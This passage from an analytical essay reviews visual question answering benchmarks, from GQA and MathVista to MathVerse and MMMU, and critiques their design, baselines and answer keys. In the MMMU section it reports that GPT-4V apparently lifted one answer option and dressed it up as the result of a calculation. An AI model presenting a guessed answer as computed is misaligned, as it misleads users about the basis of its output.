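In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) applied the method to real images. Photographs don't come with scene graphs, so they used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had marked the objects and described their attributes and relations. They merged synonyms in these annotations and removed unlikely relations. Their "question engine" then generated questions from the graphs using 524 sentence patterns, about half adapted from questions in VQA.

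Suppose a graph records a white table, a red apple linked to it by the relation "on", and a green apple in a bowl. The engine decides to ask about the first apple's color. "What color is the apple?" would be ambiguous, and "the red apple" would give away the answer. The engine therefore identifies the apple by its relation to the table and asks, "What color is the apple on the white table?" The matching program is

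select: table → filter: white → relate (subject, on): apple → query: color.

It finds the table, checks that it is white, follows the "on" relation to the apple and returns "red". The engine can also use a plausible wrong answer to create a two-way choice ("red or green?") or a question whose answer is no ("Is the apple green?").

This process gave 22,669,678 questions about 113,018 images. The raw questions had the same kind of language priors as VQA, because most apples in photographs are red, for example. Hudson and Manning grouped the questions by subject and type, such as those about the color of apples, and threw out many with common answers. If a group had 700 answers of "red", 250 of "green" and 50 of "yellow", they might keep 150, 100 and 50. Always guessing "red" would then be right half the time instead of 70%.

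GQA smoothed the distribution of answers but kept them in the same order of frequency. It suggested that the changed answer distribution in VQA-CP might unfairly penalize models for learning how the world usually looks, whereas smoothing only makes such knowledge less useful. Smoothing raised the entropy of the answers by 72% and, with some further trimming, left a balanced set of 1.7 million questions.

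People scored 89.3% on GQA, and the best model, MAC, scored 54.1%. A question-only model scored 42.1% according to the paper's abstract, or 41.07% in its results table. Adding a simple image network to the question-only model raised its score to only 46.55%. The models did much worse on open questions, which can't be answered with yes, no or one of two options. On these, the question-only model scored 22.69% and MAC 38.91%, while people scored 87.4%.

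### Five measures besides accuracy

Because GQA's programs show how questions relate to each other, Hudson and Manning could check more than whether each answer was right. They added five measures:

| Measure | What it records | Question-only model | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | After a correct answer, accuracy on other questions whose answers follow from it | 68.68% | 81.59% | 98.4% |
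| Validity | Whether the answer is of the right kind, such as a color for a color question | 96.39% | 96.16% | 98.9% |
| Plausibility | Whether the answer ever occurs with that subject in the dataset, so apples can be red but not purple | 87.30% | 84.48% | 97.2% |
| Grounding | How much of the model's attention falls on the relevant part of the image | – | 82.24% | – |
| Distribution | How far the overall spread of the model's answers is from the true spread (lower is better) | 17.93 | 5.34 | – |

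Consistency is the most informative. If a model correctly answers that a red apple is to the left of the white plate, it should also answer that the plate is to the right of the apple. MAC got about one in five of these follow-up questions wrong, which suggests that many of its correct answers didn't come from a consistent representation of the scene. But even a model that saw the image without the question scored 62.40% on consistency, with an accuracy of only 17.82%. It must give the same answer to every question about an image, and presumably many of the questions that follow from a "yes" also have the answer "yes". Later researchers built stricter consistency tests.

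Validity and plausibility were poor measures of vision. The question-only model scored slightly higher than MAC on both, since a model can learn that apples are red or green without seeing images. Most of MAC's errors were plausible answers that were wrong for the picture.

The grounding result is harder to interpret. MAC directed 82% of its attention to the relevant regions and still got almost half the questions wrong, so attending to the right regions was not enough to produce correct answers. The grounding score also depends on how the model receives the image. It fell to 43% when Hudson and Manning supplied the image as a plain grid instead of a set of detected objects.

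The distribution measure shows whether a model ever gives the less common answers, but not whether it gives them to the right questions. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) measured that directly by scoring common and rare answers separately in the GQA question groups whose answers were still lopsided after smoothing. LXMERT, the best model they tested, scored 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones. With a stricter definition of "rare", the models' accuracy on rare answers fell to about 30 points below their overall accuracy.

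Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received the true list of objects from the annotations instead of the image. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models fell back on typical answers largely because they failed to recognize the objects in the image. If so, better vision would help more than training methods designed to suppress priors. They tried three such methods, and none improved accuracy on rare answers. One raised a model's score on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 52.0% but lowered its accuracy on rare GQA answers from 42.1% to 32.2%.

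### Objections to GQA

One objection is that people don't ask questions like GQA's "Does the person in front of the cabinets have brunette color?" Hudson and Manning defend the language by pointing out that a MAC model trained only on GQA scored 52.1% on VQA. That is respectable, but the same model scored 68.3% when trained on VQA, and a much simpler model trained on VQA scored 51.6%. The two kinds of question overlap but are not interchangeable. Kervadec and colleagues accept the artificial syntax in exchange for control over the data, which seems reasonable for a diagnostic test but less so for a measure of general ability.

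Errors in the scene graphs are a more serious problem. CLEVR's images are generated from its scene graphs, so the graphs cannot be wrong, but GQA's graphs describe existing photographs and contain only what annotators noticed and recorded. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, checked 600 questions by hand. The reference answer was wrong for 6.7%, including one that described a white door and a green logo as the same color. In another 4.3%, the object was not clearly visible in the image, and in 5.8% the question could refer to more than one object.

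GQA also accepts only one answer per question, where VQA collected ten. The reference answer to "Who is holding the bat?" is "batter", so "batsman" is marked wrong. Luo and colleagues found that 9.1% of the questions had this problem with synonyms or broader terms. When they gave credit for close alternatives, LXMERT's score rose from 60.06% to 64.55%, a large change when the leading models were often only a few points apart.

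The last objection is that the steps called "reasoning" are lookups, such as selecting a table, checking its color, moving to the apple and reading off another color. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (2020) describes a model that was almost perfect on GQA when given the true scene graph, and identifies its detection of relations as a clear weakness. *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that progress in the field was coming mainly from better perception.

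I think this objection is largely right about GQA. Once a model has identified what is in the picture and how it is arranged, very little is left to work out. The CLOSURE results show that chaining lookups isn't trivial, but even a longer chain isn't the kind of reasoning needed for a physics problem. A GQA score is best read as a measure of how well a model can find the objects, attributes and relations that a sentence describes.

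### Questions that need outside knowledge or reading

CLEVR and GQA don't test knowledge from outside the picture, because a program can't generate questions about facts missing from the image's scene graph. Other researchers went back to human-written questions to test that knowledge.

Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) noted in *OK-VQA* that workers had judged over 78% of a sample of VQA questions to be answerable by a child of ten or younger. Their own dataset has 14,055 questions that require a fact not shown in the image. For example, one asks which American president is associated with the teddy bear in the picture. To make answers harder to guess from the question alone, they removed questions once an answer had come up more than five times. A model given only the question scored 14.93%. One of the stronger VQA models of the time scored 26.41%, and adding a component that retrieved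 outside information raised this only to 27.84%.

Many of these questions still required only one fact. In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), two of whom had also worked on OK-VQA, criticized that dataset for relying on "simple lookup knowledge", such as the capital of a country. Their own questions were meant to require reasoning as well as knowledge. In one, a model has to infer that an old man riding a cart probably has trouble walking. They discarded any question that an existing VQA model could answer, then had three workers vote on each of the rest. These checks eliminated 60% of the candidates and left 24,903 questions.

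A-OKVQA has no programs, so it has no exact record of the reasoning steps. Instead, workers wrote three short explanations of why each answer was correct, and researchers could use these to train models. The main score still depended only on the final answer.

TextVQA tests a more basic ability, reading text in images. Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, cite a study in which up to 21% of the questions visually impaired people asked about their surroundings involved text, such as the temperature setting on an oven. Leading VQA models were very bad at these, partly because they chose from a fixed list of common answers, which couldn't include every license plate or brand name. Singh and colleagues collected 45,336 questions about 28,408 images containing text, and built a model whose answers can include words copied from the output of separate text-recognition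 software. Even so, the gap between people and models was significantly larger on TextVQA than on VQA v2.

### VQA v2 runs out of room

That gap was narrowing on VQA v2. Singh and colleagues list the 2017 VQA Challenge winner at 65.32% and the 2018 winner at 68.49%. Their own model reached 69.21% in 2019.

Large-scale pretraining brought further gains. In this approach, a model learns from millions of pairs of images and text before it trains on a particular dataset. LXMERT, from 2019, used about 9 million pairs and learned partly by filling in hidden words and objects. It scored 69.9% on VQA v2 validation questions in Kervadec and colleagues' comparison, against 63.5% for the design that had won in 2017. By 2021, AliceMind-MMU had passed the human score with about 81%.

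Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Schwenk and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this had happened to many visual question answering datasets. Differences in wording also lowered the human score on VQA v2. To distinguish models clearly from one another or from people, researchers needed harder questions with less disputable answers.

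## 2022 to 2024: ScienceQA, MathVista and the use of diagrams

School exam questions come in graded levels of difficulty, and their answers follow from a curriculum rather than from the wording of ten annotators, as in VQA. Large language models made such questions usable as tests. Earlier VQA models had learned little beyond what was in their training dataset. By 2022, a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only language model, had learned a good deal of school science from its training text and could write out several steps of working. The next question was whether models could still do this when part of the problem was in a picture.

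Existing tests were poorly suited to measuring mathematical reasoning about images. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that only a small portion of the questions in general datasets of everyday scenes required mathematics. Text-only tests had plenty of mathematics, but some were becoming too easy. For example, GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

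### ScienceQA: pictures for half the questions

*Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced ScienceQA, a collection of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school courses for grades 1 to 12. They cover natural science, social science and "language science", which includes grammar and how to look up a word in a dictionary. Most come with a lecture that gives general background, such as how magnets attract and repel, and an explanation of why the answer is correct.

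The lectures and explanations were the main novelty. In the paper, researchers trained UnifiedQA, a fairly small language model, to write them, and gave GPT-3 two solved examples that included them before each question.

| Who answered | Answer only | Answer, then lecture and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 70.12% | 74.11% |
| GPT-3 | 73.97% | 75.17% |
| People | 88.40% | – |

The gains in the right-hand column must have come from the explanations that the models saw in training or in the solved examples. The models gave the answer first, and a language model writes from left to right, so the explanations they wrote afterwards can't have helped them find it. When GPT-3 had to explain before answering, its accuracy fell sharply, apparently in part because it sometimes stopped before it reached an answer.

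Both models received a captioning program's descriptions of the pictures, because neither could process images. GPT-3 still scored within about 13 points of people, and it outscored every model in the paper that received the images themselves.

This was possible partly because only 48.7% of the questions have an image. Random guessing succeeds about 40% of the time on ScienceQA, since many questions have only two or three options. A model that answered every text-only question correctly and guessed on the rest would therefore score about 71%. A model could also raise its overall score by learning more grammar. The overall score mainly measures school knowledge, so calling it multimodal is misleading.

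The separate score for questions with images is more informative. GPT-3 with explanations scored 67.43% on these and people scored 87.50%, a gap of 20 points. On questions with neither an image nor an accompanying passage, the gap was only eight points. The image score should still be compared with a no-image baseline, because GPT-3 got two thirds of these questions right with a short caption in place of the image, and such a caption leaves out most of what a diagram contains.

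### MathVista: 31 datasets in one test

Lu and colleagues built MathVista mostly from existing questions, taking up to 400 from each of 28 datasets. Nine of the datasets were mathematical, including several on geometry. The other 19 were general visual question answering datasets, among them VQA v2, TextVQA, A-OKVQA and ScienceQA.

A program searched the general datasets for mathematical questions by selecting those that had a numerical answer or contained words such as "fewest", "total" or "half". Three annotators then voted on whether each question involved mathematical reasoning, which had to go beyond counting objects or reading a number off the image. This is a stricter standard for reasoning than GQA's, where most steps were lookups.

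Lu and colleagues also wrote questions for three kinds of image that the existing datasets lacked:

| New dataset | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| IQTest | 228 | Patterns in puzzle figures |
| FunctionQA | 400 | Graphs of functions |
| PaperQA | 107 | Figures and tables in research papers from August 2023 |

The full test has 6,141 questions, a little over half of them multiple-choice. They cover five tasks: charts and other figures, geometry problems, word problems with pictures, textbook questions, and general visual question answering. Lu and colleagues also label the questions by type of reasoning. Arithmetic reasoning is the most common, at 34.1% of questions, followed by statistical (30.5%), algebraic (28.5%), geometric (23.3%), numeric common-sense (14.0%), scientific (10.7%) and logical (3.8%). The shares add up to more than 100% because many questions have several labels.

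Before each response is scored, GPT-4 extracts a short answer from it, using five examples as a guide. From "The line graph saw its maximum peak between 2007 and 2008", for instance, it should extract the list [2007, 2008]. In a check of 200 responses, it extracted the answer correctly more than 99.5% of the time.

### The first MathVista results

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 49.9% on a 1,000-question subset called testmini, while people scored 60.3%. The researchers entered the questions into OpenAI's chatbot by hand in October 2023 because OpenAI had not yet opened the model to automated testing. The second column of the table shows the best result for text-only GPT-4, which received the questions and two solved examples but no images.

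| Task | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4V | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and figures | 20.1% | 43.1% | 59.7% |
| Geometry problems | 44.7% | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Word problems | 8.6% | 57.5% | 73.0% |
| Textbook questions | 46.2% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| General questions | 31.3% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| All | 29.2% | 49.9% | 60.3% |

Without the images, GPT-4 scored only about three points higher on MathVista overall than a program that always gives the most common answer for the type of question, which scores 26.3%. By this measure, MathVista was a far better test of image use than ScienceQA.

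On geometry problems, by contrast, text-only GPT-4 scored within six points of GPT-4V and within four points of people who could see the diagrams. A typical problem states in words which lines meet where, which angles are equal and how long the sides are, and the diagram mostly repeats this.

In the word problems, the numbers are often only in the picture. One problem shows a table of a racing driver's laps on five days (53, 53, 53, 55 and 55) and asks for the mode, the number that occurs most often. But a model needs to read little from the image except text. Lu and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the image and gave the output to GPT-4, which wrote a short program to find the mode and answered 53 correctly. Given such output and machine-written captions, GPT-4's accuracy on word problems rose from 8.6% to 31.2%.

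The human score of 60.3% came from workers on Mechanical Turk. Lu and colleagues gave each question to five workers with long, nearly perfect records on the site. They counted only those who had at least a high school diploma and passed two elementary arithmetic questions. Workers had 20 minutes to answer these two and five test questions, or just under three minutes each. About 31% of MathVista's problems are at high school level and 11% at college level. GPT-4V scored higher than the workers on geometry, but they were working under a time limit and may not have studied the subject in years.

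Human reviewers checked 250 responses from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and found that 6.8% gave a correct answer with a partly wrong explanation and another 8.1% gave a correct answer with a completely wrong one.

### From 49.9% to 90.7%

The MathVista scores that developers reported rose quickly. The *MathVista (testmini)* page on There's AI For That lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 73.7% on April 5, 2025, and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 at 84.3% and 86.8% on April 16. By June 2026, LLM Stats listed a small model, Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking, at 81.4%. The highest score LLM Reference listed in late 2026 was 90.7%, which ByteDance reported for its Seed2.1-Pro.

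A score 30 points above the human baseline mostly shows that the baseline was easy to beat. It also leaves little room for higher scores, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* page, which covers results for 263 test subjects, does not class the test as saturated. The subset can still separate weaker models from stronger ones.

These scores are also more exposed to contamination than Lu and colleagues intended. To limit this, they withheld the answers to 5,141 questions, but they published the answers to the 1,000 in testmini, the part that model developers usually report. Many of the source datasets were already public. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj include MathVista in a generation of tests that often draw on exams, textbooks and web pages, while the models being tested train on huge and undisclosed amounts of web data. Contamination is therefore plausible, but this doesn't establish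 how much of the rise from 49.9% to 90.7% came from it.

The no-image baseline from 2023 is also out of date, because newer models know more and guess better. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a test about school science diagrams that supplied some of MathVista's questions. A benchmark can therefore depend less on its images over time even if its questions stay the same.

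### MathVerse: one problem in six versions

MathVista could not settle whether models used the text or the diagram when a geometry problem gave the same facts in both. In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first tested this by removing the text that repeated the diagram from 120 problems in existing benchmarks, including MathVista and the university-level MMMU. Most models' accuracy dropped significantly, and even fell below their accuracy with the original text but no diagram.

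They then collected 2,612 high school problems on plane geometry, solid geometry and functions. Annotators sorted the text of each problem into three kinds of information and produced six versions of the problem. Suppose a problem reads: "In triangle ABC, point D lies on side AB and point E lies on side AC. DE is parallel to BC. AD = 4, DB = 2 and DE = 6. How long is BC?"

The first sentence is "descriptive information", which anyone can see in the diagram. The parallel lines are an "implicit property", which takes a closer look to recognize. The three lengths are "essential conditions", without which the problem has no answer. The versions distribute these as follows:

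| Version | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Everything | Diagram |
| Text-only | Everything | None |
| Text-lite | Parallel lines, lengths, question | Diagram |
| Vision-intensive | Lengths, question | Diagram |
| Vision-dominant | Parallel lines, question | Diagram with the lengths marked |
| Vision-only | A brief instruction to answer | Diagram with the lengths, parallel lines and question written on it |

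The mathematics is the same every time. Because DE is parallel to BC, triangles ADE and ABC have the same shape. AB is 4 + 2 = 6, so the sides of ABC are 6/4 times as long as those of ADE, and BC is DE × 6/4 = 6 × 6/4 = 9.

In the text-only version, a model can find this without a picture. In the text-lite version, it has to look at the diagram to see that D and E are on the sides of the triangle. In the vision-dominant version, it must also match each number to the right segment. If it swaps the 4 and the 2, it will calculate 6 × 6/2 = 18, which is wrong even though the reasoning is sound.

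The vision-intensive version requires the model to identify from the diagram that DE is parallel to BC, but geometry students learn not to assume that lines are parallel because they look parallel. Unless the diagram marks them as parallel, a careful solver could reasonably say that the problem doesn't give enough information.

### What happened without the diagram

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 788 of the problems. The table shows answer accuracy; random guessing would score 12.4%.

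| Version | People | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 71.2% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Text-only | 41.7% | 48.7% | 28.9% | 27.3% |
| Text-lite | 70.9% | 41.4% | 26.1% | 23.5% |
| Vision-intensive | 61.4% | 34.9% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Vision-dominant | 68.3% | 34.4% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| Vision-only | 66.7% | 31.6% | 21.4% | 22.2% |

(The running text of the paper gives GPT-4V 41.1% on the text-only version. The 48.7% in its results table fits better with the statement that GPT-4V beat people there.)

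With the full text, removing the diagram lowered GPT-4V's score by 6.0 points and that of Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max by 1.8. Two open models, InternLM-XComposer2 and SPHINX-MoE, lost 5.8 and 3.9 points. Google's Gemini-Pro gained 1.0 point, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 gained 2.7, although it scored below chance both times. One point is about eight of the 788 problems, so the gains are too small to support much of a conclusion.

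The paper's abstract claims that some models, including Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, had over 5% higher accuracy without the diagram. Those figures come from a separate score that also gives credit for correct steps in the solution. The share of correct final answers fell for both models.

A small loss doesn't show that a model ignores diagrams, because the text-dominant version repeats much of what they contain. A more revealing comparison is between the text-only version and the text-lite one, which replaces the description with the diagram. People scored 29 points higher with the diagram than with the description. GPT-4V scored seven points lower with the diagram, and Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini-Pro also did better with the description.

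GPT-4V did use the diagrams, however. Text-only GPT-4 scored 46.5% with the full text, but 20.7% on the text-lite questions, where it had neither the description nor the diagram. GPT-4V scored 41.4% on the same questions with the diagram. The two models differ in more than vision, but a gap of more than 20 points is hard to explain if GPT-4V had not used the diagrams. When the text left out the description, GPT-4V could get much of the missing information from the diagram, though less reliably than from text.

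Moving the lengths into the diagram lowered scores further. From the text-lite to the vision-dominant version, GPT-4V lost 7.0 points and people lost 2.6. When the whole problem was in the picture, GPT-4V scored 23 points below its text-dominant result, while people scored less than five points below theirs.

The human scores are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten college students and gave each of them only one version, so that nobody could carry information from one version to another. Each version therefore had fewer than two students on average, and a difference of a few points between versions may only reflect differences between the students. That might explain the students' low score on the vision-intensive version, or the unstated properties might. The 29-point loss without the diagram is probably too large to come from differences between the students.

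One of the paper's examples shows how luck can affect a single comparison. The problem involves a circle of radius 1, and the task is to find the sum of two squared lengths. Given the full text, GPT-4V correctly answered 2, but only after wrongly concluding that two points in the figure coincide. In the vision-dominant version, it made a different mistake and answered 4. In the accuracy table, this counts as a problem that GPT-4V could solve until the information moved into the diagram, although its reasoning was wrong in both versions.

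Newer models do much better. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 81.2% on "MathVerse-V", which appears to be one of the versions that rely most on the picture. If so, the large gap between text and diagram scores in the 2024 results was mostly due to the limits of the models at that time.

### Mathematics, reading and seeing

Early results give a lot of support to the objection that these tests reward mathematics and reading more than seeing. GPT-4, given only the text, beat almost every vision-language model on the text-dominant MathVerse problems. The two best open models in that comparison had trained on extra mathematical problems. On MathVista, GPT-4V scored higher than people on algebraic reasoning (53.0% to 50.9%) but far lower on numeric common sense (20.1% to 53.8%), where many of the questions are about ordinary photographs. Poor estimation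 may explain part of that last gap, but GPT-4V's success on MathVista clearly did not come from strong vision.

The usual reply is that real problems mix all three. A student who photographs a worksheet needs a model that can read the labels, understand the figure and do the algebra, and won't care which of these failed if the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about the vision-only version, noting that photographing a problem is often easier than typing it out. Lu and colleagues mention uses that also combine text and images, such as education and the analysis of statistical data.

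This is a good defense of the tests as measures of usefulness, because if people want help with homework, it makes sense to test homework problems. But anyone who makes this argument concedes that the overall score is not a measure of seeing, since better algebra can also raise it. People also disagree about which skill the tests overemphasize. Zhang and colleagues criticized MathVista for having too little mathematics, because many of its questions are about charts, photographs and puzzles.

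MathVerse deals with the objection better than the other two tests because it keeps the mathematics the same across versions of each problem. If a model solves a problem from the text but not from the diagram, weak algebra is an unlikely explanation. The design is less useful for identifying what went wrong with the diagram. The vision-dominant version mainly adds numbers and symbols to the diagram, so GPT-4V's seven-point loss could come from misreading a label, attaching it to the wrong line, or misunderstanding the figure.

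## 2023: MMMU and university exam questions

MathVista tested only mathematics, and most of ScienceQA's questions are at elementary or middle school level. MMMU, short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning, appeared in November 2023 with university-level questions in 30 subjects. Some of the older tests were getting easy by then. Yue and colleagues report that CogVLM, an open model, scored 85% on VQA v2 and 92% on the ScienceQA questions with images, but 30% on MMMU, where random guessing would have scored 24%.

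### Why a test of "expert AGI"

Yue and colleagues wanted to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks. Their target was "expert AGI", the third level on a scale of AGI that other researchers had proposed that year. A system at this level performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a broad range of tasks. University exams seemed a natural place to start because they test people who are becoming skilled in a subject. MMLU, a well-known text-only test, already used exam questions, but experts also work with X-rays, circuit diagrams and financial tables.

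The MMMU paper says that a strong score should be necessary for expert AGI but is not sufficient, because no MMMU score translates directly into a percentile of skilled adults and exams are only one kind of task. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a system is expert AGI, though a low score is evidence that it isn't. This limit hardly mattered in 2023, when the best models got over 40% of the questions wrong, but it matters much more now that they get few wrong.

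### How the questions were collected

Yue and colleagues first went through common university majors and kept those in which images regularly carry useful information. They dropped law and linguistics, for example, because they couldn't find enough suitable questions. The 30 subjects they kept, with 183 subfields, fall into six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering.

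More than 50 university students, including some of the paper's authors, then collected questions in their own fields from textbooks, quizzes and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary. Every question had to be in English, be at college level, include at least one image, and have an unambiguous answer, which could be either one of the listed options or a short response. A question could meet these rules even if it could be answered without the image.

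The collection process produced about 13,000 questions. The researchers looked for duplicates by comparing wording and web addresses, and coauthors checked the formatting and corrected typos. They then sorted the questions into four levels of difficulty and removed the "very easy" ones, about 10% of the total. A second team reviewed the questions for quality, but most of the steps the paper describes in detail concern form and difficulty, not whether the reference answers are right.

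The finished test has 11,550 questions, 94% of them multiple-choice. There are 30 types of image, including paintings, maps, sheet music, chemical structures and brain scans. The most common are diagrams and tables, which appear in 3,184 and 2,267 of the 10,500 questions in the main test set.

MMMU interleaves text and images, so an image can appear anywhere in a question or serve as one of the answer options. One medical question has three MRI images of the same breasts, each made with a different technique, and names the technique in the sentence where the image appears. A model has to keep track of which image is which to identify the cause of the abnormality. About 7% of the questions have more than one image.

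The questions come in three sets:

| Set | Questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 150 (five per subject) | Solved examples to put in a prompt |
| Validation | 900 (30 per subject) | Choosing settings and quick evaluation |
| Test | 10,500 | Main results |

At first, only the test answers were secret, so researchers had to submit their models' test responses to a server for scoring. Developers mostly reported the validation score instead, which they could calculate themselves. The test answers have also been public since February 12, 2026, according to the project's code page, MMMU-Benchmark's *MMMU Benchmark*.

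To reduce contamination, Yue and colleagues told the students to prefer questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of the textbook. That would help if a model's training data included only the page with the question, but not if it included the whole textbook. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj note that researchers have therefore had to look for signs of contamination afterwards.

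### A question that needs its picture, and two that don't

One mechanical engineering question asks how fast a boy must throw a rock horizontally from point A for it to just clear an obstruction at point B. The options are 18.014, 24.014 and 28.014 meters per second. The text gives no distances, so a model has to read them from the diagram, which shows point A at a height of 26 meters and the top of the obstruction at a height of 16 meters, 40 meters away.

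The rock can therefore fall 26 − 16 = 10 meters on its way to B. A student has to know that an object thrown horizontally falls as fast as one that is simply dropped, so that the distance fallen is ½gt², where g is 9.81 meters per second squared and t is the time. Solving for the time gives

t = √(2 × 10 / 9.81) ≈ 1.428 seconds.

The rock has to cover 40 meters in that time, so its speed must be 40/1.428, or about 28.01 meters per second, which is the third option.

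GPT-4V read the diagram correctly, found the right time and only had to divide. Instead, it calculated how long the rock would take to fall all 26 meters, went through several confused steps and gave a speed of 24.014, the second option. Its final formula gives about 7.3 when worked out with the numbers it used. The model seems to have taken 24.014 from the options and presented it as the result of a calculation.

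Other questions can be answered without the picture. A design question names the dining room of the Robie House, a Frank Lloyd Wright building in Chicago, and asks what creates the feeling of a "room within a room". The photograph shows the answer, tall chair backs and lamps at the corners of the table. But someone who has studied Wright will remember the chairs, and someone who hasn't can still work out that tall chair backs enclose a space better than the folding or low-backed chairs in the other options.

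A marketing question describes a golf instructor who records four students' scores before and after a class, and asks which statistical test to use. The picture is a table of the scores, which does not affect the choice. The reference answer, "a test of two independent means", is also doubtful, because both sets of scores come from the same four people and so are not independent. The standard method is a paired test, which checks whether the average of the four differences is zero, and the closest option to that is "a test of a single mean". GPT-4V chose the reference answer and received full marks, although a statistics teacher would probably mark that answer wrong.

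Researchers later removed many of the questions that models could answer from the text alone when they built MMMU-Pro.

### The first results

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test set. BLIP-2, the best open model when the paper first came out, scored 34.0%. The table also includes a baseline from text-only GPT-4, which answered without the images.

| Discipline | Random choice | GPT-4 without images | BLIP-2 | GPT-4V |
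|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 24.1% | 32.9% | 49.2% | 65.3% |
| Business | 24.9% | 28.5% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Science | 21.6% | 30.6% | 27.3% | 48.4% |
| Health and medicine | 25.3% | 41.3% | 33.7% | 63.5% |
| Humanities and social science | 22.8% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 76.3% |
| Technology and engineering | 24.8% | 28.4% | 30.4% | 41.7% |
| All | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.0% | 55.7% |

GPT-4 without the images scored as well overall as the best open model, BLIP-2, did with them. BLIP-2's language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, scored 31.2% by itself, and BLIP-2 scored less than three points higher with the images. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, gained about as little over its own language model.

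Yue and colleagues attribute the higher scores in art and the humanities to more natural images and questions that need less reasoning. This explanation fits the open models well but GPT-4V less well, because GPT-4V's business score is only a point below its art score, even though many business questions involve calculations from tables. On questions with tables, GPT-4V scored 61.8%, while none of the five open models in that comparison reached 30%. GPT-4V struggled more with less familiar notation. It scored 38.6% in music, where random choice scored 31.7%.

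The text also accounts for much of the humanities scores. On the 112 literature questions, GPT-4 scored 82.1% without the images and GPT-4V scored 89.3% with them.

To see whether a text version of the image would be enough, the researchers gave two language models either machine-made captions or the output of text-recognition software. Accuracy rose by less than two points in every case:

| Language model | Question only | With recognized text | With caption |
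|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.0% | 31.9% | 32.7% |

They took this as a sign that MMMU requires a model to interpret text and images together. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because these two language models might have failed many of the questions even with a perfect description of the image. GPT-4 would have been a better subject, since similar aids had raised its score considerably on MathVista's word problems. There were also exceptions to the overall averages, such as FLAN-T5-XXL's literature score, which recognized text raised from 56.2% to 75.0%, presumably because many of those images contain writing.

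GPT-4V's score fell from 76.1% on easy questions to 55.6% on medium ones and 31.2% on hard ones. BLIP-2 scored 41.0%, 32.7% and 28.5% on the same three levels. On the hard questions, GPT-4V led by less than three points, and neither model did much better than guessing.

### What went wrong in 150 answers

Yue and colleagues randomly sampled 150 questions that GPT-4V had got wrong and had expert annotators identify the root cause of each error. The annotators attributed 35% of the errors to perception, 29% to lack of knowledge and 26% to reasoning. The rest were mostly misread questions (6%) and refusals to answer (3%), along with a few faulty reference answers and failures to extract the model's answer.

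Some of these diagnoses are convincing. One accounting question shows a company's accounts in a table and asks for its retained earnings, the profit it has kept over the years. The correct method is to take the opening balance, add the year's profit and subtract the dividends: $4,200 + $21,600 − $8,000 = $17,800. GPT-4V used this method and got the profit and dividends right, but gave the opening balance as $6,000, which is from a different row. Correcting that one number corrects the answer, so the mistake seems clearly perceptual.

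Other errors are harder to classify. If GPT-4V misread something because it didn't know what to look for, the annotators were supposed to count the error as lack of knowledge. This rule is reasonable, but it means the 35% for perception excludes many failures to interpret a picture. The annotators also sometimes found the rule hard to apply. The paper's main text attributes GPT-4V's failure to understand the double circles of a finite automaton to lack of knowledge, but the appendix labels it as both a perceptual error and a lack of knowledge. Four other cases in the appendix have two labels.

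One question asks for the interval between two written notes, G and E-flat, which are a minor sixth apart. GPT-4V identified them as F and D, a major sixth apart. The annotators suspected that it may have arrived at "major sixth" first and worked out the D from that, in which case the wrong answer caused the second misreading. GPT-4V's response also wrongly stated that one of the other options, a compound perfect fourth, doesn't exist in music theory.

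In a finance case, the annotators' diagnosis seems to be wrong. The question asks which point on a graph marks the best portfolio of risky assets. The textbook answer is the point where a certain straight line just touches a curve. GPT-4V explained this and chose F, but the reference answer is E. Either the line touches the curve at E and GPT-4V misread the graph, or it touches at F and the reference answer is wrong. The annotators recorded a reasoning error even though they accepted both GPT-4V's theory and its reading of the graph.

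The appendix includes two examples labelled as errors in which GPT-4V's answer matches the printed reference answer. In one, about an abstract painting, the annotators' explanation supports a different option from the one printed as correct. In the other, about trade between two countries, GPT-4V apparently reached the reference answer after mixing up the figures for the two goods. The table printed with that question belongs to a different one.

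The sample is also small, at 150 errors. The nine-point gap between perception and reasoning has a margin of uncertainty of about 12 points either way, so another sample could easily have put reasoning first. The study shows that GPT-4V failed in all three ways, none of them rare, but it can't support a ranking of the three. It also doesn't cover the questions that GPT-4V answered correctly for bad reasons.

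### Where the human range comes from

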